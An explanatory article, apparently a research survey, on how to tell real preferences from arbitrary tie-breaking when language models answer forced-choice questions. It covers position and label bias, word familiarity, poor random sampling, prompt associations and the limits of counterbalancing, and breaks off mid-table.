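# Telling real preferences from arbitrary tie-breaking when a language model is forced to choose

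## What does a forced choice record?

Forced-choice elicitation is a method for studying what large language models value. A researcher describes two options, instructs the model to reply with the letter of the one it prefers, and repeats this over many pairs to produce a ranking. Economists and psychologists used such questions with people long before researchers used them with language models. A forced choice is a question that must be answered with one of the listed options, so the chooser can't decline or call a tie. The model therefore answers even when it has no preference to report. The letter it gives then depends on tie-breaking, which is whatever settles the answer when the chooser's valuation of the options does not. The data look the same whether an answer came from a preference or from tie-breaking.

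### One letter, several explanations

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to compare pairs from a set of 500 possible states of the world. They put two descriptions under the headings Option A and Option B, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". Suppose a model answers A when option A is "You receive a pet parrot" and option B is "AIs gain the legal right to own property", two outcomes from their examples.

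The model may have answered A because it ranks the parrot higher. It may also tend to pick whichever option comes first (position bias) or whichever is labeled A, wherever it appears (label bias). The first option is usually also labeled A, so swapping the two descriptions doesn't separate these biases from each other. The wording may also have influenced the answer, such as "prefer" instead of "select" in the question or a familiar word like "parrot" in one of the options. Or the model may have picked A at random and been about as likely to pick B.

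*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a study of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), is designed to account for these possibilities. It presents every pair in both orders, under several wordings of the question, with randomised identifiers instead of fixed labels.

*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) reports a case in which the option's letter determined the answer. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, was given a value dilemma twenty times with the options in each order. It answered B all forty times, so the value it sided with changed whenever the labels were swapped. Fable 5, another Anthropic model, stayed on one side of the same dilemma in 93% of answers, changing its letter when the labels were swapped. A researcher who had used only one order would have seen twenty identical answers from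 Opus and had good reason to report a firm commitment.

More than one of these explanations can also apply at once. A faint preference for the parrot and a bias toward the first position can together produce the answer A, and that one letter doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Preference, indifference and incomparability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines its basic terms using one relation, "at least as good as", written $X \succcurlyeq Y$. Strict preference for $X$ means that $X \succcurlyeq Y$ holds and $Y \succcurlyeq X$ does not. Indifference means that both hold, so the chooser values the options equally. If neither holds, the options are incomparable, meaning that the chooser has no ranking of them. The entry's examples include a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the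 giant panda.

Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse because in both cases a person favours neither option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells an example the philosopher Joseph Raz used to distinguish them. Someone could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career looks better. They don't look exactly equal either, because a slightly better legal career would then beat the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. Any small improvement to one option settles the choice under indifference, but it may not under incomparability. Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases. Some attribute them to vague language or missing knowledge, while Ruth Chang holds that the two careers stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls "on a par". This dispute matters less than it might seem for interpreting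 a model's answers, because on all of these accounts the chooser has no clear verdict that could determine which letter it picks.

Decision theorists describe a choice by the set of options that the chooser has not ruled out. If a model strictly prefers the parrot, the set contains only the parrot. If it is indifferent, the set contains both options. If the options are incomparable, the set contains both when the chooser accepts any option that no alternative beats, and it is empty when the chooser insists on an option at least as good as every other. All three states look the same in a forced choice because it yields one letter in every case, and that letter does not show what else was in the set.

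This creates a problem for anyone who infers preferences from choices. The simplest rule for doing so counts $X$ as at least as good as $Y$ if the chooser ever takes $X$ when $Y$ is available. In a forced choice the chooser always takes something, so the rule classes every pair as either ranked or tied. Incomparability cannot appear in the results, even if the model does find the options incomparable. Indifference can appear, but only if the chooser takes $X$ on some occasions and $Y$ on others. Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, studies the case in which observers only ever see an indifferent agent take one of the two, so the simple rule yields a strict preference. Danan's remedy, which develops a 1954 suggestion by the statistician Leonard Savage, is to change the options by small sums of money and see whether the selection changes.

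The problem is older than language models, and economists still work on it. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) examines which kinds of choice setting would let an analyst tell an indifferent person from an indecisive one. Researchers can also allow more answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds "Equal" and "Depends" to dilemmas with two possible actions, roughly the two replies that a forced choice rules out.

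Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing from picking in "Picking and Choosing" (*Social Research*, 1977). People choose when differences in their preferences determine which alternative they take. They pick when their preferences are symmetrical and they take one anyway, like a shopper reaching for one of forty identical tins. Sunstein adds in *Picking vs. Choosing* that picking pervades ordinary life and is easier than choosing. The shopper makes no mistake by picking a tin, but an observer would be wrong to conclude that the shopper liked that tin best.

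*The Concept of Picking* says that when an agent picks without a reason to prefer one option, it falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. A shopper might take the nearest tin, and a language model might choose whichever option is labeled B. Unlike the shopper, the model can make the same choice forty times out of forty.

### How a model arrives at a letter

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Before each token it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax rule then turns these scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token from them. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, who had twelve models choose between investment portfolios by answering A or B, write the rule as

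$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

where $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $\tau$ is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the draw is. If A and B between them take practically all of the probability, only the gap between their logits matters:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(u_A - u_B)/\tau\right)}$$

Suppose A's logit exceeds B's by 0.2. At temperature 1 the odds for A are $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22 to 1, which is a 55% chance of choosing A. Cutting the temperature to 0.1 multiplies the effective gap by ten, so the odds become $e^{2}$, or about 7.4 to 1, and the chance rises to 88%. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the token with the highest logit, which is A on essentially every run.

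| Logit gap in favour of A | Share of A at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | At 0.1 | At 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 60% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | over 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | nearly 100% |

At temperature 0, each of the three rows would produce about a hundred A's in a hundred repetitions, whether the model was nearly undecided or strongly favored A. Perfectly consistent answers at that setting are therefore not evidence of a strong preference. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked each prompt ten times at temperature 1, where a gap of 0.2 would split the answers roughly evenly.

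Sampling at temperature 1 is not enough on its own, though. The logit gap measures how much the whole prompt shifts the model toward A, so it combines the effects of position, label and content. If being listed first adds 5 to option A's logit, a model that values the two options equally will still answer A 99.3% of the time.

Models do not always choose one of the permitted options. In the portfolio experiment, most put nearly all of their probability on the permitted letters, but Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, put about a quarter of it on other tokens. Companies may also hide the probabilities. Buchanan and Foster could read logits directly from the open-weight models, but for the models from Anthropic and OpenAI they had to estimate the probabilities by asking repeatedly and counting the answers.

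The arithmetic applies to a model that answers immediately. Buchanan and Foster used only models that did not reason first, and they describe their measurements as capturing a model's default preference before it reasons. When a model writes out its reasoning, the final letter tends to follow from the last lines of that text. The gap between the options at the final token can then be very large even if the answer was decided several sentences earlier by a nearly even choice.

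### Four tests of a real preference

If a single letter proves so little, what would show that a preference lies behind it? There are four things to check:

- The answer follows content and not format. When the options trade places or labels, the letter changes and the selected option stays the same.
- It responds to improvements. Making an option better makes the model more likely to select it.
- It survives irrelevant changes, such as a synonym in the question or an extra option that is worse than everything already on the list.
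- It predicts other behaviour. A model that "prefers" the parrot on a questionnaire should lean the same way when the choice comes up inside some other task.

A model can pass one of these and fail another, as the portfolio experiment shows. Buchanan and Foster offered each of twelve models two identical portfolios, labelled A and B, and scored the results from 0 (always the same letter) to 1 (an even split). Nine models scored below 0.1. Since the portfolios didn't differ in content, the format alone produced these answers. But when one portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve models favoured it in every pair, once the researchers had cancelled out the effect of position.

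Buchanan and Foster then added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. This should not have affected the choice between the original two, but it shifted their relative odds in every model. On an index where 1 means no shift, scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.12 for Google's Gemma 4. A score of 0.12 means the odds moved by a factor of about 15. The researchers conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the intensity of their preferences is not, and that the instability becomes visible only near indifference. That is reassuring for lopsided comparisons but discouraging for close ones, where tie-breaking matters. It also shows that the improvement test proves little when the improvement is large, because a model can recognise that more return and less risk is better without having a settled view on how to trade one against the other.

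Prediction can also mislead when it is the only evidence of a preference. A habit of taking the first item will predict a model's behaviour very well in any task that involves a list. And an answer that stays the same under every rewording of a questionnaire may still have no bearing on what the model does elsewhere.

The four tests can be applied without deciding whether models have experiences, although philosophers disagree about what preferences are. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists machines among the agents that mentalists take to lack such states. Behaviourists hold that preferences are only patterns in choices. Functionalists identify preferences by their roles in weighing options and motivating action, so a preference is real if the best theory of the behaviour requires it. A mentalist can use the tests to check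 whether a model behaves as if it had preferences. Even a strict behaviourist needs them to tell whether a pattern depends on what the options describe, such as parrots or property rights, or only on their letters, as when a model always chooses B.

The distinction matters in practice because auditors use forced choices to report what a model values. Won and colleagues warn that a model that always picks the same answer letter can look neutral in such a report. If the options are always shown in the same order, that habit can also look like a strong preference. Serious conclusions can depend on the difference. For example, Mazeika and colleagues infer from forced choices that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten Christian lives for the life of one atheist.

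In fairness testing, a model that must choose between two equally qualified applicants may favour one group because it values that group more, or because it breaks ties arbitrarily, by name or position in the list. The rejected applicant loses out either way, but the remedies differ. Shuffling the order spreads the effects of position bias evenly but doesn't change a preference for one group.

Claims about model welfare depend most directly on the distinction between real preferences and arbitrary tie-breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one view on which a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of her wishes, usually excluding misinformed or self-defeating ones. Anyone extending that view to language models has to identify their wishes first, and a tendency to answer B does not count as one.

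## How do language models choose when nothing favours either option?

To isolate tie-breaking, researchers need questions where "no preference" is the right answer. They can offer a model two identical options, tell it to toss a coin, or describe a chooser who doesn't care about the difference. If the tie is real, any pattern in the answers must come from something other than a preference. It can come from an option's position, its label, how familiar its words are, the model's inability to answer randomly on request, or associations between an option and something else in the prompt.

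### Position

Position bias is easiest to see when the options carry no labels. In *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, Alonso (2026) gave 42 models thirty pairs of ordinary words, such as "cup" and "plate" or "river" and "forest", and told them to choose one word from each pair and reply with exactly that word. Alonso ran each pair in both orders, ten times per order at temperature 0.7, then repeated this with a short scene-setting sentence in front. The models picked the first word in 60.4% of 48,316 usable answers.

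That figure understates the effect of position, because the scene-setting sentences swayed many answers toward one of the words. Without them, the models picked the first word 75.8% of the time in the original order and 59.3% of the time after the swap. Averaging the two cancels out the effect of the words themselves and gives a rate of about 67.5% for the first position. Half the difference, about 8 points, is the effect of the words, because those that Alonso happened to list first were somewhat more popular in either position. Models differed widely. LFM2-24B, a small model from Liquid AI, picked the first word 82.4% of the time across all conditions, while the two OpenAI models averaged 48%.

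The audit, a single-author technical report, is good evidence that models as a group favour the first word, but poor evidence about what one model does with one pair. Alonso gives a margin of error of about 15 points for each combination of model, pair and condition, but each combination has only ten answers, so the margin is about 31 points at an even split. A margin of 15 points would take forty answers.

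Position matters much less when the model can work out a correct answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answers in a multiple-choice exam in each of the four positions and compared accuracy. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in English, accuracy varied by 1.5 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2's varied by 20.8 in Chinese.

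*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) takes the question away. It shows models the four options from Ukrainian legal exam questions, hides the questions and tells the models to guess. Some of them then fall back on a favourite slot:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the correct answers were | 29% | 25% | 24% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 | 24% | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 20% | 30% | 42% |
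| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2% | 59% | 29% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 0% | 7% | 1% |

The order of the options barely affected DeepSeek V4's answers when it could see the question, but it picked B 59% of the time when it couldn't. Low order bias on an exam is therefore weak evidence about how a model breaks ties.

The hidden-question test doesn't produce perfect ties, because an option can look right even without its question. GPT-5.6 guessed correctly 51.5% of the time. To separate slot habits from content, the study puts the correct option in each slot in turn. Suppose a model picks slot $j$ with probability $q_j$ whatever the options say. It will then be right with probability $q_j$ when the correct option sits there, so its four accuracies must add up to 1:

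$$\sum_{j=1}^{4} P(\text{correct} \mid \text{correct option in slot } j) = \sum_{j=1}^{4} q_j = 1$$

A sum clearly above 1 means the content also influenced the answers. Nova Pro, from Amazon, had a sum of 1.09, which was not distinguishable from pure habit in the study. The sum was 1.43 for Sonnet 4.6 and 2.01 for GPT-5.6. Sonnet's accuracy ranged from 12% when the correct option came first to 65% when it came last, so both its slot habit and the content shaped its answers.

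Models seem to rely on position when they are uncertain. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) compared 41 model checkpoints and found that less accurate and more uncertain models changed their answers on a larger share of questions when the options were reordered. Position should therefore matter most in a tie, where the content gives no guidance. Choices between personal names fit this. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to choose the first name as the second. In its regression, order had a larger effect than the names' gender, age, popularity or race.

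It is less clear where the habit comes from, but the prompt can cause part of it. When Li and colleagues put five worked examples before each question, without step-by-step reasoning, the variation in DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose from 1.6 to 10.1 points.

### Labels

Early evidence suggested that models were biased more by the letters labelling the options than by the options' positions. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models. On questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the letters, Llama 30B answered A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. The researchers then shuffled the letters, so that B could label any option, and in a separate test removed them and had the model give the option's text. They measured how unevenly a model performs across letters, and GPT-3.5 scored 5.5 normally, 5.1 with shuffled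 letters and 1.0 with none. They concluded that models give some letter tokens more probability than others before the content has any effect. They also found position bias, but it was irregular and depended on the model and the task.

*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated the shuffling test and found that the results varied too much between models to rule out position. Some newer results suggest the opposite of the 2023 finding. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic ones and with digits. Sonnet 4.6 picked the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits, so the letter A had little to do with why it avoided that position. The labels made more difference to how often it picked the last option, which was 41.5%, 47.7% and 31.0% of the time respectively. The study calls the bias "positional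 first and token-dependent second". But Cyrillic letters and digits also come in a fixed order, so the test can't distinguish a bias towards the last position from a bias towards the last symbol in a series.

Labels without an order avoid that problem. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven recent models to choose at random among equivalent options, and replaced the usual letters with geometric shapes, Greek letters or random strings. The answers stayed lopsided, often more so than before, and now favoured particular new symbols. Labels evidently still affect 2026 models, and unfamiliar labels are not necessarily neutral.

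Training can cause label bias. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), models trained on two-option questions chose A and B too often when given ten options, while models trained on ten-option questions spread their answers almost evenly. To isolate label bias, a researcher can shuffle labels independently of positions or drop them. Without labels, though, the model must write out the option, so the option's wording can affect the choice.

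### Familiar words

In Alonso's audit, the models' choices depended heavily on the words offered. With both orders pooled, the models chose "sweet" over "bitter" 90.6% of the time, "smooth" over "rough" 88.3% and "quiet" over "loud" 87.1%. One obvious explanation is that models trained to predict text may produce the more common word.

The audit gives that guess little support. Across the 30 pairs, the correlation between how much more common a word was than its partner and how often it won was 0.235, which accounts for about 5.5% of the variation and could easily be due to chance. The more common word won 19 pairs, compared with the 15 expected by chance. "Mellow" beat "sharp" in 70% of answers even though "sharp" is roughly fourteen times as common. Alonso points out that this rules out only the simplest version of the idea. A word can be rare in general and still be a typical one-word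 answer, or often appear beside the other word in the pair.

Some of these pairs may not be ties. Most people like sweet things better than bitter ones, and "smooth" and "quiet" also sound more pleasant than their opposites. A model that valued pleasantness would choose these words, but so would a model that had only learned how people write about them. Alonso picked pairs in which neither word is correct, but one may still be more attractive than the other. The finding about position still holds because swapping the order of the words cancels out the effect of their appeal. The 90.6% for "sweet" is harder to interpret, since this evidence doesn't show whether it reflects a preference or a tie-break.

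In open-ended questions too, word frequency seems to help determine which answers are likely candidates, without settling which one models give most often. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, a vegetable and other everyday things, in 96 categories. The models mostly gave the same answers, with "oak" making up 95% of the trees. Within a category, more common words tended to get more answers (the average rank correlation was 0.30), but the most common word was the top answer in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it got 4 of 828 answers, while "carrot" got 92%. If models answered in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would make up 12% of a category's answers on average, but it made up 63%.

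Stronger claims about familiarity need care. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports correlations between −0.76 and −0.95, depending on the model family, between answering correctly and choosing a popular option. But every wrong option in that test was more popular than the right one, so even random mistakes would contribute to the negative correlation.

Familiarity could also affect choices through reward models, which score answers during training. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that, in all ten reward models it examined, more common words got higher scores as answers to a question about the "best" thing. Much of this arose because positive words are common. After an adjustment for this, the link held in two of the ten models for "best" and eight for "worst". To keep familiarity out of a forced choice, a researcher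 can match the options for word frequency, or replace each with a synonym and see whether the answer changes.

### Requests for a random answer

A model with no preference between two options may still pick one far more often than the other, because an even split would require something like a coin toss, and current models are bad at this even on request. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls. It answered 42 in 78% of them. When the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. It also gave 7 in 97% of calls for a number from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of coin tosses.

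Raising the temperature doesn't rescue the coin toss. In one test the researchers told the model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it answered A every time. On some such tasks the gap between the two leading logits exceeded 14. A 70/30 split means odds of 7 to 3, so the temperature $\tau$ would have to satisfy

$$\frac{14}{\tau} = \ln\frac{7}{3} \approx 0.85, \qquad \tau \approx 16.5$$

OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2, at which A would still get 99.9% of the answers. Yet the model interpreted the task correctly. When the researchers asked it to describe the 70/30 distribution in a single reply, it gave the right percentages, and when they reversed the percentages, it always answered B.

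The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant makes this worse. Jang and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the requested and actual distributions of answers, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For the open model OLMo-2, the distance was 0.24 after pretraining on text, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Further pretraining without instructions had no such effect on Qwen2.5. The later training stages probably increase the distance because they reward a single good answer and don't reward variety across separate conversations.

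Many of a model's favourite answers disappear when the setting of the request changes. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 4,442 "choose a random X" requests as 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. On average across four models, a single answer dominated the plain version of about half the requests. Only about a quarter of those favourites survived the rewriting. One model still chose "monarch" as its butterfly in 93% of scenarios, whereas its choice of 42 as a number fell from 73% to 13%, and 3 became its most common answer. A favourite that survives is at least a stable habit, but not necessarily a preference, since the monarch may just be the butterfly that comes up most readily in any setting.

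Changing the language of the prompt is another useful test, because translation doesn't change the coin toss. In tests by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.1 answered heads 84% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but mostly answered heads in French. A model's own description of its choice doesn't help identify a real preference, as *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found for models that claimed to be choosing at random between social groups.

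This failure makes every other source of tie-breaking look stronger, because a meaningless bias can make a model trained to give one confident answer pick the same option in nearly every repetition.

### Associations with the rest of the prompt

The scene-setting sentences in Alonso's audit had large effects. The models chose "bitter" over "sweet" 10.1% of the time on the bare question and 99.8% of the time after a sentence about black coffee. A sentence about a bakery case, which might be expected to favour "sweet", instead cut its share from 90.3% to 38.3%. The instructions didn't make coffee or bakeries relevant to the choice, though a reader might reasonably take either sentence as a hint.

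Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, removed the hint by declaring the chooser indifferent. They had models simulate a user and answer questions on that user's behalf. One question offered two phone cases with the same price, fit and grip, one in vivid tangerine and one in muted pewter. The researchers changed the user's attitude to risk, from liking variable outcomes to liking stable ones, and looked at whether the colour choice changed too. They did this under three conditions:

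- **Bare:** the prompt described only the attitude to risk and left colour out.
- **Directional:** the prompt added a colour preference, such as "The user strongly prefers muted, understated finishes."
- **Neutral:** the prompt added that "The user has no consistent leaning in color saturation."

A model that changes its colour choice in the bare condition breaks no instruction, because it may reasonably guess that a risk-taker likes bright colours. In the other two conditions the prompt settles the matter, so the attitude to risk should not affect the colour.

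The measure was again total variation distance, this time between the answers for the two versions of the user:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i} \left| P(i \mid \text{risk-seeking}) - P(i \mid \text{cautious}) \right|$$

With two options, $S$ is the difference between the two probabilities of choosing tangerine. If the model chooses tangerine 70% of the time for the risk-seeking user and 40% for the cautious one, then $S = 0.30$. The researchers computed $S$ separately for each order and labelling of the options before averaging, so that opposite shifts couldn't cancel out. They counted a case as sensitive when $S$ exceeded 0.15.

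An indifferent person can pick pewter every time out of habit, so the measure doesn't require a 50/50 split. If the model picks pewter 90% of the time for both users, $S$ is 0 and the answers are compatible with indifference about colour. If it picks tangerine 60% of the time for the risk-seeker and 40% for the cautious user, $S$ is 0.20. The user's attitude to risk is then affecting the choice of colour, even though the pooled answers split exactly 50/50.

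The main test ran five open-weight models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, on 477 "worlds". Each world combined a question with an invented rule for what the user values, under which the changed attribute had no bearing on the choice. Some paired risk with colour, and others paired attitudes to time with sound feedback. With a stated direction, 0% to 3.6% of worlds were sensitive, depending on the model and the direction, compared with 37.7% to 76.3% with a declaration of no preference. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. Because the 477 worlds reuse only 40 question texts, the researchers also tested 160 newly written questions, with one of the five models replaced. They found 51% to 81% of these questions sensitive under neutrality.

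Where a world was sensitive in both the bare and the neutral condition, the choice moved in the same direction in 1,237 of 1,240 cases, so the shifts weren't noise, and the declaration of indifference had left the original association in place. In 515 of 800 evaluations on the new questions, a model shifted its choices by more than the threshold even though it reported the user's neutrality with at least 90% accuracy. Telling two of the models to take the first option in a tie still left between 30% and 90% of question texts sensitive.

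To find out how risk influenced a colour choice, the researchers blocked attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens when processing later ones, along two possible routes. The first ran from the words about risk to the words declaring indifference, and could have let risk affect the declaration itself. Blocking it didn't reliably reduce the shift in colour choices and often increased it. The second ran from the words about risk directly to the tokens for the options and the answer, which the model processes as it compares the options. Blocking this route cut the shift by 72.1% to 87.8%, and the models could still report the user's neutrality. But the same route carries information that a model needs for real decisions about risk, and when it was fully blocked, the attitude to risk had almost no effect on those decisions either.

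A second intervention explains why a stated direction works. Attention weights set how much information a token receives from each earlier token, and value vectors carry that information. Giving the neutral declaration the value vectors of a directional one cut the shift by 87.3% to 99.3%, while transplanting only the attention weights had small and inconsistent effects. A stated colour preference therefore adds a push toward one colour that is strong enough to outweigh the association, without stopping risk from reaching the choice. Declaring "no preference" adds no such push, so a weak association can decide the answer.

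The usual checks for position and label will miss this kind of tie-breaking. The model can choose the vivid case in both orders and under any labels, so its answer follows content, which is the first requirement of a real preference. Yet by stipulation the user has no preference about colour. An answer can be systematic, and even depend on what the options describe, without reflecting a preference. A researcher can detect this kind of tie-breaking by changing something irrelevant elsewhere in the prompt and seeing whether the choice changes.

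### Is a role-played user evidence about the model itself?

This experiment is only partial evidence of how models choose when nothing favours either option, because the models were answering a question about a fictional user who was indifferent. The researchers never measured whether the models themselves lean toward tangerine or pewter.

A model that shifts its answer could, however, be making a sensible prediction about people instead of breaking a tie badly. A person with "no consistent leaning" might still take the bright case a little more often if she enjoys risk. Some of the evidence counts against this explanation. In a test with 60 investment decisions, the prompt said that the funds' brochure colours were random and that the user didn't care about colour. Switching the user from cautious to risk-seeking raised the rate at which models chose the riskier fund by 95.0 percentage points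 when its brochure was vivid, and by 69.5 when it was muted. It is hard to see what sensible prediction would produce that difference, although only three of the five models showed a large one. The phone-case results could still reflect sensible predictions about people.

The mechanism is the part most likely to apply when a model is asked for its own preference. The model still compares the options in light of the rest of the prompt, which always contains something else, such as a system prompt, an earlier question or a remark about coffee. If the model has no view of its own, a stray association can decide the choice. But the comparison between directional and neutral declarations comes from fairly small open-weight models, and declared indifference may not work inside a model the way an actual lack of preference does. Testing the model's own preferences would mean finding a pair of options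 that it treats as tied, then changing an irrelevant detail of the prompt to see whether the tie breaks the same way.

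## Does swapping the order of the options solve the problem?

The usual remedy for position and label bias is counterbalancing, which means asking each question in both orders equally often and pooling the answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, calls it the only workable remedy when a company's interface to a model returns only text. Telling the model that the options are in random order doesn't remove the bias, and neither does asking it to reason step by step.

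Asking each question in both orders stops a constant bias from looking like a preference, but it doesn't show what the model would have answered without the bias. When a model answers "A" in both orders, it has chosen a different option each time. Mazeika's group interprets this as the model's way of expressing indifference, while Won's group considers it a failed measurement.

### What pooling removes and what it leaves

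Suppose the format, through position and label together, adds $b$ to the logit gap in favour of answering A. Suppose also that the model favours option X over option Y by $v$, measured in the same units. When X is option A, A leads by $b + v$. When X is option B, A leads by only $b - v$. The order-averaged share is how often the model chooses X across both orders, and at temperature 1 it equals

$$\bar{P}(X) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(v+b) + \sigma(v-b)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

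If the model values the options equally, $v$ is 0 and the two terms add up to exactly 1, so the share is 0.5 however strong the bias is. But the share also moves toward 0.5 when the model does have a preference. With $v = 1$, an unbiased model would choose X 73% of the time, and this is what happens as the bias grows:

| Bias toward A ($b$) | X chosen when it is option A | X chosen when it is option B | Order-averaged share |
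|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 2% | 51% |

The preference is equally strong in every row. In the last two rows it is a masked preference, which means it is too weak to overcome the position bias, so the most likely answer is A in both orders. At temperature 0, those two rows would both be 50%.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found this compression in real data by reanalysing an experiment by Laurito and colleagues. In that experiment, models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film, and every pair appeared in both orders. In the 27 runs that recorded which position the model picked, position decided 8% to 84% of the items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. Leaving those items out changed a run's result by 14.5 percentage points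 on average and by 42 at most.

The compression can also create a difference between two results that doesn't reflect preference. Llama 3.1 70B decided 72% of the items by position when judging its own product descriptions, against 26% for the others. According to Żatuchin, this lowered the share for its own text from 0.83 to 0.63. The pooled shares alone would suggest that Llama had a weaker preference for its own text. Among the items where it picked the same text in both orders, the gap of about 20 points shrank to 2 and changed sign.

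Averaging over many questions also hides order effects on individual questions. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated the answer options on a social-bias benchmark that lets the model abstain. Using one fixed order misstated the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but moving the options made the model switch between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the questions.

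### "Always A" as a way of expressing indifference

Mazeika and colleagues asked each model "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" ten times per prompt, swapped the two outcomes, and pooled the counts. If a model always picks the option in the same position, each outcome gets a pooled score of 0.5, which they treat as the right answer for that pair.

The 500 outcomes, which range from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, form 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about. A program started with random pairs, estimated how much the model valued each outcome, and then favoured pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated values and few comparisons so far. This saves money but leads to more close comparisons, where position bias is most likely to decide the answer.

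To turn the counts into values, the researchers fitted a random utility model, in which each option has a value plus noise and the chooser takes the higher total. They used the Thurstonian version, which gives outcome $x$ a normal distribution with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

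Here $\Phi(d)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $d$. If both variances are 1 and the mean of $x$ is higher by 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time. The probability is one half only when the means are equal. So when a language model answers A in both orders, the pair counts in the fit as evidence that the two outcomes are equally valuable.

Mazeika and colleagues defend this treatment in an appendix. Order effects became rarer in larger models, but on a handful of uncertain pairs GPT-4o still leaned heavily toward A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet toward B. They argue that such a habit is "a learned mechanism for indicating neutrality". A model with no preference still has to answer, and it can do so by always giving the same letter, as a bored survey respondent might always tick the first box.

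The claim that a real tie makes GPT-4o repeat one letter is well supported. In Buchanan and Foster's test with identical portfolios, the model scored 0.009, which corresponds to giving the same letter about 99.5% of the time. But the appendix's argument depends on the converse, that a repeated letter indicates a tie, and the appendix offers two pieces of evidence for that.

Across many language models, the utility model predicted held-out choices much better when the researchers averaged over both orders. This is a good reason to average, but it is weak evidence that order effects indicate indifference. The utility model has no term for position, so any answer that depends on position counts as noise. Removing that noise should improve the fit whether the language model was indifferent or had a preference that position bias was hiding. Even if the utility model correctly predicts that two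 outcomes have similar values, the language model may still slightly prefer one.

When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has meaningful preferences about money and cars, and that it answers A at $3,000 because it is indifferent between them.

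### A masked preference would produce the same example

Suppose instead that GPT-4o prefers $3,000 to the car, but only slightly, and that the format adds 3 to the logit gap in favour of A. The other numbers here are also invented:

| Sum offered | Money's lead over the car | A's lead with money first | A's lead with the car first | Most likely answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −4 | −1 | 7 | B, then A (the car both times) |
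| $3,000 | 1 | 4 | 2 | A both times |
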